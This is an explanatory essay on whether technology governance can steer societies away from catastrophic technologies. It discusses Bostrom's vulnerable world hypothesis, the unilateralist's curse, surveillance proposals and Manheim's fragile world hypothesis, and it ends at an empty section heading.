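# Whether governance decides which technologies a society reaches, and whether catastrophic ones can be avoided

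## What is being asked, and the ideas it rests on

Technology governance covers the laws, funding decisions, institutions and publication rules through which a society influences what its scientists and engineers develop. Governments fund some lines of research and forbid others, journals and patent offices affect who learns of a result, and treaties commit states to forgo certain weapons. Scholars disagree about how much governance changes the technology sequence, the order in which a society acquires technologies. The disagreement matters more when a technology within reach could destroy the society that builds it. If governance can change the sequence, a society may be able to avoid such a technology, or at least prepare better for it. If governance cannot, and every line of development leads to such a technology, continued research ends in catastrophe unless something other than the choice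 of research protects people.

### "Easy nukes" and the urn of inventions

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction along the way. Physicists later established that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular arrangement. He calls this case "easy nukes".

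Szilard would have wanted to keep such a discovery secret, as he tried to do with the real one. But to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. Suppose he and Albert Einstein had then convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics in the United States outside guarded government laboratories. Students and professors forced out of their field would have speculated about the reason, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found it independently. Simple arithmetic supports this pessimism. If each of *n* people who know a secret has an independent probability *p* of publishing it, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which tends to one as *n* grows. With *p* at 1 per cent, it is 63 per cent for a hundred people and over 99 per cent for five hundred.

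Once the secret was out, governments could only have tried to restrict the ingredients. They could not have eliminated metal, and old glass would have remained available for a long time. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, attackers destroy many cities, people abandon others, and the authorities enforce a ban on glass and batteries with informants, raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody left can build a bomb from scrap.

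In the actual world, only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom wrote, and no terrorist group is known to have owned one. He gives treaties and anti-proliferation work part of the credit. But those measures could target fissile material, which is scarce and hard to make. If nuclear weapons could be made from glass and batteries, the same governments with the same treaties would have found very little to inspect. Any judgment of how well governance handled nuclear weapons has to allow for this luck.

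Bostrom generalizes the case by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default" destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck rather than careful policy.

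In this simple form, the picture leaves no room for steering, because nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it. Bostrom therefore amends it. The balls may have textures that give some clue to their colour. Elastic bands may join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. The urn is probably tubular, because some technologies have to come out before others can, and many people are reaching into it at once, competing for profit and citations. Much of the dispute about governance is about how reliably texture predicts colour, how tightly the bands tie useful balls to harmful ones, and whether anyone can hold back the crowd.

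### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The simplest version of the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, if people go on developing technology, they will eventually acquire a "set of capabilities" that makes it extremely likely that civilization will be devastated, unless they have by then moved far enough away from the present world order.

Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation below extinction. An event counts if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. By his comparison, 15 per cent of the population is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He uses the lower threshold because he wants to know when the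 danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies such as mass surveillance or world government, and disasters well short of extinction would be bad enough for that.

Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features. First, states lack the surveillance and means of interception to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do something highly illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Murders, for example, still happen in well-run states. Second, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states see vital security interests at stake. Third, actors from individuals to states have a wide range of human motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would act to destroy civilization even if they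 had to sacrifice a great deal. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no threat of punishment could deter, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

He sorts the ways in which a technology could devastate such a world into four types:

- In a Type-1 vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual suffices to bring it about, as in "easy nukes". The more harm a single use does, the less easy it has to be: if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities might survive, but if the same team could release a pathogen that kills billions, civilization probably would not last more than a few years.
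- In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors gain both the ability to cause devastation and an incentive to use it. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", is a Cold War in which each side could track the other's missile submarines and destroy its whole arsenal by attacking first.
- A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. In "worse global warming" the climate is several times more sensitive than it really is, and emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3.
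- A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people would run, in the mistaken belief that the benefits exceeded the costs. In "surprising strangelets" a physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter. Analysts consider the chance negligible, but calculations can be wrong: the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15.

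The types require different responses from governance. Very effective policing might stop the lone bomb-maker, but it would do nothing about two superpowers afraid of each other, who need an enforceable agreement. The strangelet case is harder to address because the actors are already coordinated and go ahead anyway. Only better knowledge beforehand, or more caution from whoever goes first, would help.

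The hypothesis predicts catastrophe only if technological development continues and the world order stays roughly as it is, and Bostrom considers what might happen if either changed. He thinks general relinquishment, a deliberate decision not to develop technology at all, is hopeless, because it would require nearly all inventive activity to stop everywhere and would itself be an existential catastrophe. Changing people's motives would do little to reduce Type-1 dangers. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause mass destruction, would cut that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The number of such people a future black ball would require is uncertain over several orders of magnitude, and halving the number who exist is a change of less than a third of one order. The remaining options are far stronger preventive policing and far stronger global governance. Bostrom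 acknowledges that both could bring oppression, and he doesn't judge whether they would be worth it overall.

Nor does he try to prove the hypothesis. He regards its truth as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. That seems to be about what his argument supports. "Easy nukes" shows that a black ball is conceivable and that nobody arranged for the actual bomb to be hard to build, but it doesn't show what is still in the urn.

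### Three claims to keep apart

Three claims are easy to confuse: that governance changes the sequence of technologies a society reaches, that some sequences contain technologies that devastate civilization by default, and that every route to advanced technology contains such a technology.

Observation can tell us a good deal about whether governance changes the order in which societies reach technologies. A technology is accessible when its prerequisites (knowledge, materials, tools) are in place and somebody is able and allowed to build it. Governance affects permission directly, and the prerequisites through funding and control of materials. If governance has an effect, societies with similar knowledge but different rules should acquire different technologies, or the same ones at different dates, and a new law or subsidy should change what inventors produce. If inventors in separate places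 reached the same technologies in the same order whatever their institutions, that would be strong evidence against an effect.

Changing when a technology arrives is enough to make this claim true. Researchers sometimes defend dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that if a scientist's efforts made no difference to when a discovery comes, they would waste time and resources, and the scientist should stop for that reason. Even a month's difference could matter if the technology imposes a significant risk every month until defences are ready.

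The claim that some sequences contain a devastating technology is harder to check, and thought experiments are not a way to check it. The best support would be a feasible technology, described in enough detail for others to check. It would have to combine great destructive power with either ease of use or strong incentives to use it, and there would have to be no defence against it in sight. The claim would be weakened by reasons to think that physics or biology rules out such combinations, or that defence generally keeps pace with attack.

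A single safe route would refute the claim that every route contains a dangerous technology, so a list of dangerous inventions, however long, cannot establish it. One would have to show either that a dangerous technology is a prerequisite of the goal, which depends on how technologies build on one another, or that any society that continues doing research will discover it anyway.

Whether an invention is a black ball depends partly on what already exists when it arrives. On Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes once some technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. If that protection comes first, the vulnerability need never open, so an invention that would ruin one society might be manageable in another. But he warns that for some dangers, perhaps including nuclear weapons, no protective technology may be possible. In that case, changing the sequence of inventions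 would not help, and only a changed world order or great luck would.

### Determinism, path dependence and completion

Technological determinism is a family of views that technology develops along a course human choice does little to alter. (The term also refers to a different thesis, that technology determines how societies are organized.) A strong determinist would hold that the order of inventions and even their approximate dates are fixed, while a more moderate one would say this only of the technologies eventually reached. Path dependence means that people's later options depend on which option they took earlier. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, lists several ways it can arise: the first technology may attract the investment, set the standard, gather the users or shape the regulations, making things harder for later technologies.

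These two ideas need not conflict, although they appear to. The technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) proposed in *The Future of Humanity*, helps show why. According to the conjecture, unless research effectively ceases, "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" will eventually exist. The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as powered flight or fast calculation, rather than particular devices, and it does not imply that anyone will use a capability that exists.

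The reasoning is that even if a society neglects a capability or refuses to fund it, general research continues, and instruments and understanding improve. Eventually either an indirect route opens up, or the direct route becomes so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. On this reasoning, short-term funding decisions affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it does.

Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator illustrates both points. Babbage had the idea in the 1820s, but most of the device was not built until 1991, although Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have met the tolerances. Manufacturing limits therefore do not seem to explain the delay of well over a century. Electronic computers, however, had supplied the same capability decades before 1991. Path dependence can therefore hold for decades or centuries while the conjecture remains true. Sandberg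 calls the conjecture "in a sense a denial" of path dependence, but he too grants that path dependence shapes what a society has in the meantime, and he observes that most discussion of it has concerned relatively short stretches of history. Bostrom allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen at a different time and place, or not at all.

Bostrom names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some physically possible capability might be too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might never develop one that they could have developed, even though research continued. Sandberg concedes that the conjecture fails if taken literally. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of their components, while matter and time are finite, so some fairly simple machines will never be built. He thinks this is uninteresting, because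 what matters is whether an advanced civilization could obtain any significant capability that some person or small group wanted. He may be right, but the favourite examples, such as Leonardo's airscrew and the helicopter, are ideas that people eventually realized, which makes them a poor sample for judging whether everything important gets realized. The conjecture also has no deadline, so the absence of a technology, however long, could not refute it.

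Suppose the conjecture is true, and that one important capability devastates civilization by default and can never be defended against. Then every society that continues its research long enough will acquire that capability, and in the long run there is no difference between "some sequences" and "every sequence". Order and timing still matter in the short run, which is why Bostrom considers this moderate determinism compatible with differential technology development, the policy of delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing protective ones. Sandberg concludes more boldly from the same threat that people have good reason to act together to *prevent* the conjecture from coming true.

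### Von Neumann's lions and lambs

The classic statement of doubt about steering technology is the mathematician John von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), an essay for *Fortune* written while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He believed the world faced a crisis because the effects of technology had grown to the size of the Earth, leaving no more room to absorb them. Before looking for a solution, he dismissed the idea of suppressing particular technologies that seem especially obnoxious, calling it a pseudosolution.

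Von Neumann argued that the parts of technology and its underlying sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would prevent the harmful kinds. More immediately, useful and harmful techniques lie so close together everywhere that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Nuclear weapons belong to the same family as useful methods of releasing energy, and the knowledge needed to improve the climate would also be useful in climatic warfare. As evidence, he cited efforts to keep secret military science separate from open science, which in his experience succeeded for perhaps half a decade. He expected any division of a technical field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten years.

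The closeness also creates a temptation to break any ban on a technique with military uses, since whoever breaks it gains an advantage. The ban would therefore have to hold worldwide, but von Neumann argued that an authority able to enforce it would have to be so powerful that its existence would show that the nations had already solved their problems. Bostrom sees the same obstacle but takes it as a reason to consider building such an authority. Von Neumann thought the most important objection was cultural, because prohibition goes against the whole spirit of the industrial age. He could imagine people accepting it only after the disasters they feared had already happened. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and the only safety lay in making "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" through day-to-day judgement.

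This argument comes from an extremely well-informed man, but its evidence is thin. Military classification tests whether knowledge can be kept secret, and building a weapon takes more than knowledge. The principles of the bomb spread much further than enriched uranium did. "Never" also seems too strong for a distance that varies from case to case. Bostrom's example is the enrichment of uranium by laser, which would make nuclear power slightly cheaper and the bomb easier to build. In a case like that, it is not so hard to tell the harmful technology from the harmless one, although it is less clear whether governments could keep the harmful one out for good.

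Von Neumann conceded that separation works for a while, but five years looked like failure to him because he wanted a separation that would last. The value of a temporary separation depends on what else is happening. The economist Matt Clancy (2024) argues in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that if artificial intelligence could soon transform society, and perhaps supply defences against engineered pandemics, then delaying the dangerous biology by a few years could be very valuable. Clancy adds that one can get some of this benefit without prohibiting anything, by choosing not to *accelerate* science and putting the effort elsewhere.

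## When a dangerous technology can be bypassed and when it cannot

In Bostrom's amended urn, some technologies require others, some bring others with them, and many people are inventing at once. Turning the urn into a dependency diagram, which shows what people must have before they can build each technology, helps us work out what governance can do about a particular one.

Sandberg's examples illustrate two kinds of dependency. A telegraph requires electricity, which has no substitute, whereas a computer requires switching components, which can be relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. People can sometimes see a dependency long before anyone can satisfy it. In 1714, Emanuel Swedenborg observed that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight.

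### A small dependency diagram

Take an invented example. A society wants to reach a goal G, which might be cheap energy or a cure for a disease. It needs technology D, and it also needs either B or C:

G requires D and (B or C)

A technology is unavoidable for a goal if it lies on every route to that goal. If there are two routes to a goal G, one through technologies D and B and the other through D and C, then D is unavoidable but B and C are not.

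If B is the dangerous technology, the society can reach G through C instead. A government could ban B with fairly little sacrifice, since nobody has to give up G. But the ban binds only people under that government's authority, and B may remain the easiest route for everyone else. Funding C until it is cheaper than B can have a wider effect, because developers abroad then have their own reasons to choose C.

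If D is dangerous, funding C doesn't help. It might even do harm, because a cheaper C makes G cheaper, and more people will then want D. The society can give up G, look for a substitute for D, or accept D and try to survive it.

The hardest case is when D is harmless in itself, but anyone who has it can easily make something dangerous from it. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" example, metal, glass and batteries had many good uses, but it would also have been easy to make a nuclear bomb from them. Because people want G, D is everywhere, and avoiding the danger requires every owner to refrain from one small further step for as long as D is in use.

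Four common measures would work out as follows.

| Measure | B is dangerous | D is dangerous | The danger is a cheap by-product of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Works where people obey it, and G stays available through C | Works only if the society gives up G | Has to hold for everyone who has D, indefinitely |
| Delay | Works if C is ready in time and people then prefer it | Postpones the benefit along with the danger; worthwhile if people use the time to prepare | Worthwhile only if a defence is on its way |
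| Subsidy for C | Draws developers away from B | No help, and may increase demand for D | No help, and may spread D further |
| Control of materials | Works if B needs something scarce that C does not | Can restrict D to a few closely watched builders | Works only if the further step needs something scarce |

Sandberg's review of past attempts to restrict technologies supports the pessimistic assessments in the last column. He finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. A technology that is a cheap by-product of something everybody owns would therefore be among the hardest to ban.

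The diagram makes bypassing B look easier than it would be. If the engineers who develop C learn most of what they need for B along the way, subsidizing C also brings B closer. Bostrom meant his elastic bands to represent this effect. C also removes only one reason for building B. If B is useful as a weapon too, somebody may build it even after everyone who wanted only G has switched to C.

The opposite error is to call a technology unavoidable when it can be bypassed. A diagram contains only the routes that people know about, and an engineer who had heard only of relays would have called them unavoidable for computing. The claim that D is unavoidable could therefore be wrong because of one route that nobody has thought of, whereas the claim that B is avoidable needs evidence that C works.

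### The unilateralist's curse

The chance that somebody builds B anyway rises with the number of actors who could build it. Suppose that 20 actors could, and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that at least one builds it within ten years is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. With only three such actors, it is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26 per cent.

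If 17 of the 20 actors wanted B only as a means to G, and all switched to a cheaper C, the risk over ten years would fall from 87 to 26 per cent. But the risk from the remaining three would keep accumulating, and at the same yearly rate per actor it would reach 87 per cent after about 67 years. Making each actor less likely to build B has much the same effect as reducing the number of actors. Twenty actors who each have a 0.15 per cent chance of building it per year are about as dangerous as three who each have a 1 per cent chance.

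One of Bostrom's proposals for biology is to have laboratories order synthetic DNA from a small number of closely monitored providers, instead of each buying its own synthesis machine. Laboratories would still get their DNA, but far fewer people would be able to make whatever sequence they liked.

The 87 per cent figure depends on the twenty actors deciding independently, meaning that one actor's decision neither influences another's nor shares a cause with it. If all twenty always decided alike, perhaps because they relied on the same risk assessment, they would count as one actor, and the risk over ten years would be a little under 10 per cent. Real groups presumably fall in between. The figure also depends on the yearly chance staying at 1 per cent. That chance would rise if B became cheaper, or if actors hurried because they saw rivals getting close.

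So far the motives of the builders haven't mattered. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors with the best of motives and find that too many of their initiatives still go ahead. In their model, *N* agents each consider an initiative, and each wants to proceed only if its true value to the common good, *V*\*, is positive. Nobody knows *V*\*. Each agent estimates it with an independent random error whose cumulative distribution function is *F*. If *V*\* is negative, the probability that a given agent mistakenly thinks it positive is

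*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)

and the probability that at least one agent makes that mistake is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*)^*N*

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a lone agent wrongly goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent.

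The unilateralist's curse can occur even when no one is selfish and individual estimates of an action's value are unbiased. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the agent with the highest estimate is the one who acts, and that estimate tends to be further above the truth in larger groups. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth.

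Bostrom and colleagues give historical cases in which one party did what others had chosen not to do or simply hadn't done. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it. It may be too soon to say whether they were wrong. There is less doubt that Thomas Austin was wrong to import a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 for "a touch of home" and some hunting. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but his decision alone was enough to bring the rabbits in.

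The curse also operates in reverse, when a single dissenter can block something everyone else supports, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. This matters when the danger is a cheap by-product of D, because restraint then has to be universal. Even if every government cares only about the common good, the one that most overestimates the drawbacks of a treaty can wreck it by staying out.

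Well-meaning agents can reduce the unilateralist's curse by sharing evidence, though this may be impossible when the evidence itself is dangerous. An agent can also correct for the curse on its own by considering what it would mean to be the only one willing to go ahead. The others would probably have seen less favourable evidence, which would suggest that the agent's own estimate was too high. If true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, each agent in a group of two does best to proceed only when its estimate exceeds 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1.

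The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that an agent's choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts. Agents who understand this would not simply follow their own impressions, so the behaviour that produces the curse is not an equilibrium among strategic agents with shared goals. That seems right, and it means that the 97 per cent figure overstates the problem for a group that knows its situation. But this reasoning would not have helped Austin unless he had thought to ask why nobody else was importing rabbits.

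A simpler remedy is to leave the decision to somebody else. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013) summarizes this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Agents may keep their own opinions, but they act as the group or its institutions decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, since one person's errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. A more sensible rule is to defer to laws and customs that already guard against unilateral action.

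People have objected that such deference would have done great harm in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, lists people who did good by acting against the prevailing view, among them Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman. It also quotes Bostrom and his co-authors conceding that universal conformity might not have been beneficial on balance historically. This is a good argument against a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker when a technology might devastate civilization. The historical record consists of ventures whose failures people survived, and later successes cannot make up for a failure that nobody survives. The post accepts that weapons technology calls for caution, but it regards altruists acting alone as at most a minor part of that danger.

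### Passing through safely

If a technology is unavoidable, or if too many people can build it for restraint to last, a society has to find a way to survive it. Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, create extremely effective preventive policing, or create effective global governance. He rules out a general halt to technology but favours giving up some particularly dangerous lines of research.

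He does not expect much from changing motives either. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. A rough reconstruction of these numbers assumes that the number of destructive people needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to fall in each of *k* successive orders of magnitude. Halving the residual lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, orders of magnitude, so it protects civilization only if the required number lies between the residual's old and new sizes. The probability of this is 0.30/*k*, which is 10 per cent if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude and 5 per cent if it covers six.

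Even that may be generous. The technologies Bostrom considers range from one that lets an average person kill a million people to one that lets them kill everybody. His threshold for devastation is about 1.2 billion deaths at today's population, so reaching it would take at most about 1,200 successful attackers, and possibly only one. If all of the 8,000 or so people in the residual had the technology and succeeded, halving their number would still leave about 4,000 attackers, more than enough to reach the threshold.

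Changing motives is more promising when few people have the dangerous ability. For several years, a new biological technique might be usable only by specialists in one type of laboratory, and employers could screen them. In a nuclear standoff between two superpowers, it would help greatly if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives would help much less with damage that comes from millions of people following their ordinary interests. Suppose that a harmful action saves each person who takes it some fraction of their income, and that civilization is devastated if half the world takes it. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt half the world. If greater altruism raised the threshold from, say, 1 per cent to 2, it would avert disaster only if the saving happened to fall between those figures.

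#### The surveillance proposal

That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficiently effective policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an official at a monitoring station watches the feed and can speak to the wearer, send a drone or call the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own. Bostrom gave the tag its Orwellian name as a reminder of how else such a system could be used.

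Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about 140 US dollars per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The 140 dollars is an assumption, not an estimate of what the system would cost. The total would be a little over a trillion dollars a year, and Bostrom thinks that at this price the system would plausibly pay for itself through savings on ordinary crime.

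Reliability is probably a harder problem for surveillance than cost. If all 8,000 members of the residual make one attempt each, and a single success is enough to devastate civilization, the police can miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000 to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all. The requirement is far less severe if each success destroys one city. A police force that missed one attempt in a thousand would then fail to save about eight cities, which would be horrifying but would not end civilization. So whether surveillance could work depends heavily on how much harm one person can do, and it is least likely to work when that harm is greatest.

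Bostrom suggests that stronger social control may even have made past wars between states worse by making it easier to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. For dangers that come from states, he proposes a global authority that could forbid destructive uses of a technology and inspect every state for compliance. The two remedies depend on each other. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. Bostrom says others would have grounds for complaint even if that state had excellent institutions and refused out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy.

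Bostrom doubts that people could wait until such a technology is in sight before acting. During the Cold War, all sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. He estimates that the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear arms. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but there might be only days of warning if someone noticed that a published laboratory result made mass destruction easy. He discusses the option of building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests reducing the danger by requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use the system.

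Bostrom also concedes, in a footnote, that the remedies could make civilization more vulnerable overall. For instance, leaders with great powers of surveillance might be more prone to foolish decisions. This concession seems important because his argument shows that a world with certain dangerous technologies would need much stronger control than the present one has, but not that people could build institutions with that much control and keep them from becoming another kind of catastrophe.

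#### Totalitarianism and the apocalyptic residual

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that surveillance could increase the number of people it is supposed to stop. He notes that people join the apocalyptic residual because of what happens to them, and proposes that a significant fraction join because of totalitarianism, whether they have absorbed its ideology or suffered under it. If governments gradually extend surveillance and policing until society becomes totalitarian, they will radicalize more people. The greater danger will then seem to justify more surveillance, which will radicalize still more.

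Ćirković names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity, so when a message from an alien civilization warns her not to reply, she replies anyway and invites an invasion.

A novel is weak evidence. Ćirković also cites scholars of totalitarianism on its morbid ideological drive, but he has no data on what turns people into would-be mass killers. The novel's support for his view is also mixed, since he himself notes that Ye's main collaborator owes his radicalism to deep ecology. Still, it is quite plausible that people who suffer under a brutal government become more likely to want revenge on the world, and Bostrom does treat the residual as more or less given.

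If surveillance radicalizes people, as Ćirković fears, that would not damage Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which concerns what happens if the world does *not* adopt much stronger controls. How much it would damage his remedy depends on numbers nobody has, but invented ones can illustrate the effect. Suppose that surveillance stops 999 attempts in a thousand but doubles the residual of would-be attackers from 8,000 to 16,000. About 16 attackers would succeed, compared with 8,000 without surveillance. If it takes hundreds of attackers to devastate civilization, surveillance would still be enormously beneficial. If it takes only one, 16 successes would be fatal, but so would the eight that would have occurred had surveillance radicalized nobody. Radicalization would have to increase the residual many times over before it became the main reason for the remedy to fail.

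But a totalitarian state can oppress billions of people even without a black ball, and its leaders may control devastating weapons themselves. Ćirković thinks the vicious circle would worsen conflicts between powerful actors as well as the danger from individuals.

Ćirković's alternatives are to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can steer away from the dangerous ones, and to reduce the number of people who would cause mass destruction if they could, by opposing totalitarianism and deradicalizing people. Bostrom estimates that halving that number would achieve very little. Ćirković replies that it would still buy time, and that even where mass destruction is easy, some minimum number of people would probably have to act and coordinate. The disagreement is therefore about how many people the technology requires. If it needs a team, having fewer recruits might well prevent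 one from forming, but if one person can use it alone, deradicalization would have to reach practically everybody. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that, if the world is unlucky enough, something like the Panopticon may be necessary.

### Fragility without a black ball

The dangers discussed so far each come from a particular technology. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim argues that an accumulation of harmless and mildly harmful technologies can be dangerous too. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systemic fragility will increase until a shock sufficient to cause complete collapse becomes nearly certain.

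His basic model uses the same arithmetic as the twenty builders. If a system needs all of its *N* components, and component *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, then the whole system fails with probability

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ)

If a system needs all of its hundred components to work, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing. In Manheim's comparison, a family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and if one of these failed the farmer could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized chips, remote servers and irrigation software, and a failure in any of these can affect many farms at once.

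Fragility on its own need not lead to collapse. Manheim names three further conditions:

- People cannot go back to simpler systems. This is where path dependence comes in: farmers discard old equipment, skilled workers retire, and factories scrap the production lines for older hardware.
- Failures are rare enough for people to build far beyond the point at which they could still replace the system.
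- Failures spread from one system to another, or strike many at once because all of them rely on the same thing.

There is some evidence that seemingly separate options can depend on the same supplier or the same technique. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car manufacturers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all got their pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Later research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further back. The "Spectre" security flaws affected processors of different designs because they all used the same general technique to run faster.

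Manheim also explains why firms would not fix the problem themselves. A company can lose no more than it has, but its failure may cost others far more, so it spends less on reliability than would be best for society. Moderate spending can even increase the danger, because less frequent failures encourage people to build larger and more tightly connected systems, where a failure does more damage.

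These examples show that people often share a dependency without knowing it, but they are weak evidence that civilization will collapse. A shortage of metallic paint is a nuisance, and Manheim says the risk in agriculture is probably not yet critical. Computer networks are large and complex without being fragile, because engineers designed them to tolerate faults. Manheim accepts this but replies that engineers protect systems only against the faults they expect. The word "indefinitely" also makes the hypothesis sound stronger than it is. Any constant risk of collapse, however small, makes collapse almost certain over unlimited time, so the important question is whether fragility grows, and how fast.

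Manheim says his argument that fragility will increase would fail if new technologies favoured robustness over efficiency in every critical system, if resources became so abundant that people could easily afford spare capacity, or if failures became easy to foresee. None of these seems impossible, though he gives reasons to think that markets will not bring them about unaided.

Manheim's hypothesis challenges Bostrom's urn metaphor but not his exact claim, which refers to a "set of capabilities" and can include a dangerous accumulation of ordinary ones. Manheim says that if his hypothesis is right, the vulnerable world hypothesis follows. In that case, even a proof that no single black ball exists would not show that continued development is safe.

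Preventive policing and making people less destructive are useless against a collapse that nobody intends. Restricting some development and governing it globally could both help, because fragility is like pollution in that each firm adds a little to a danger everybody shares. But a worldwide surveillance system would itself be very large, interconnected infrastructure, and people who depended on it for their survival would have to worry about its failures too.

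Bypassing does not work in the usual way either, because there is no dangerous B to leave out. More alternatives to the technologies on which everything depends would help. If each of the hundred components in the example had an independent, equally reliable substitute, the chance that the system fails would drop from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. The substitutes must be independent, but Manheim observes that engineers usually provide a backup that is nearly identical to the original. Two copies of the same program, for example, have the same bugs. In an ecosystem, different species can fill the same role, and a disease that kills one may spare another.

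## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

A society that can neither bypass a dangerous technology nor persuade everyone to leave it alone may still be able to get protection against it first, even if people eventually develop every important capability. In the same way, a traveller who is certain to be exposed to a disease still benefits from being vaccinated beforehand.

Sandberg imagines a history in which people had vaccines before they began long sea voyages, so the voyages did not start massive epidemics in the Americas. He sees no strong reason why the voyages had to come first. People in China were inoculating against smallpox by 1549, and may have started several centuries earlier, so at least one protection seems to have been possible without any knowledge of viruses. But someone would also have had to bring it to the Americas and offer it to the people there, and the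 conquerors might not have done so.

In Sandberg's other hypothetical history, space rockets came before the discovery of radioactivity and the invention of nuclear weapons. People might then have settled away from Earth before anyone built a bomb, which would have made a nuclear war much less likely to kill everybody. He claims only "some possibility" of this, and it's the less convincing example. The settlements would have had to survive without supplies from Earth, and even then they would have done nothing for the people still there. Rockets also carry warheads, so several countries could have delivered the bomb to any city as soon as it was invented.

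Both examples assume that the two technologies do not depend on each other. Sandberg thinks many technologies develop slowly and independently, so their order is largely a matter of chance. He also notes that some inventions, such as semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances, are "sleeping beauties", known ideas that nobody invests in for a long time. If a protective technology is one of these, people could have it earlier without discovering anything new.

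### The principle and an example

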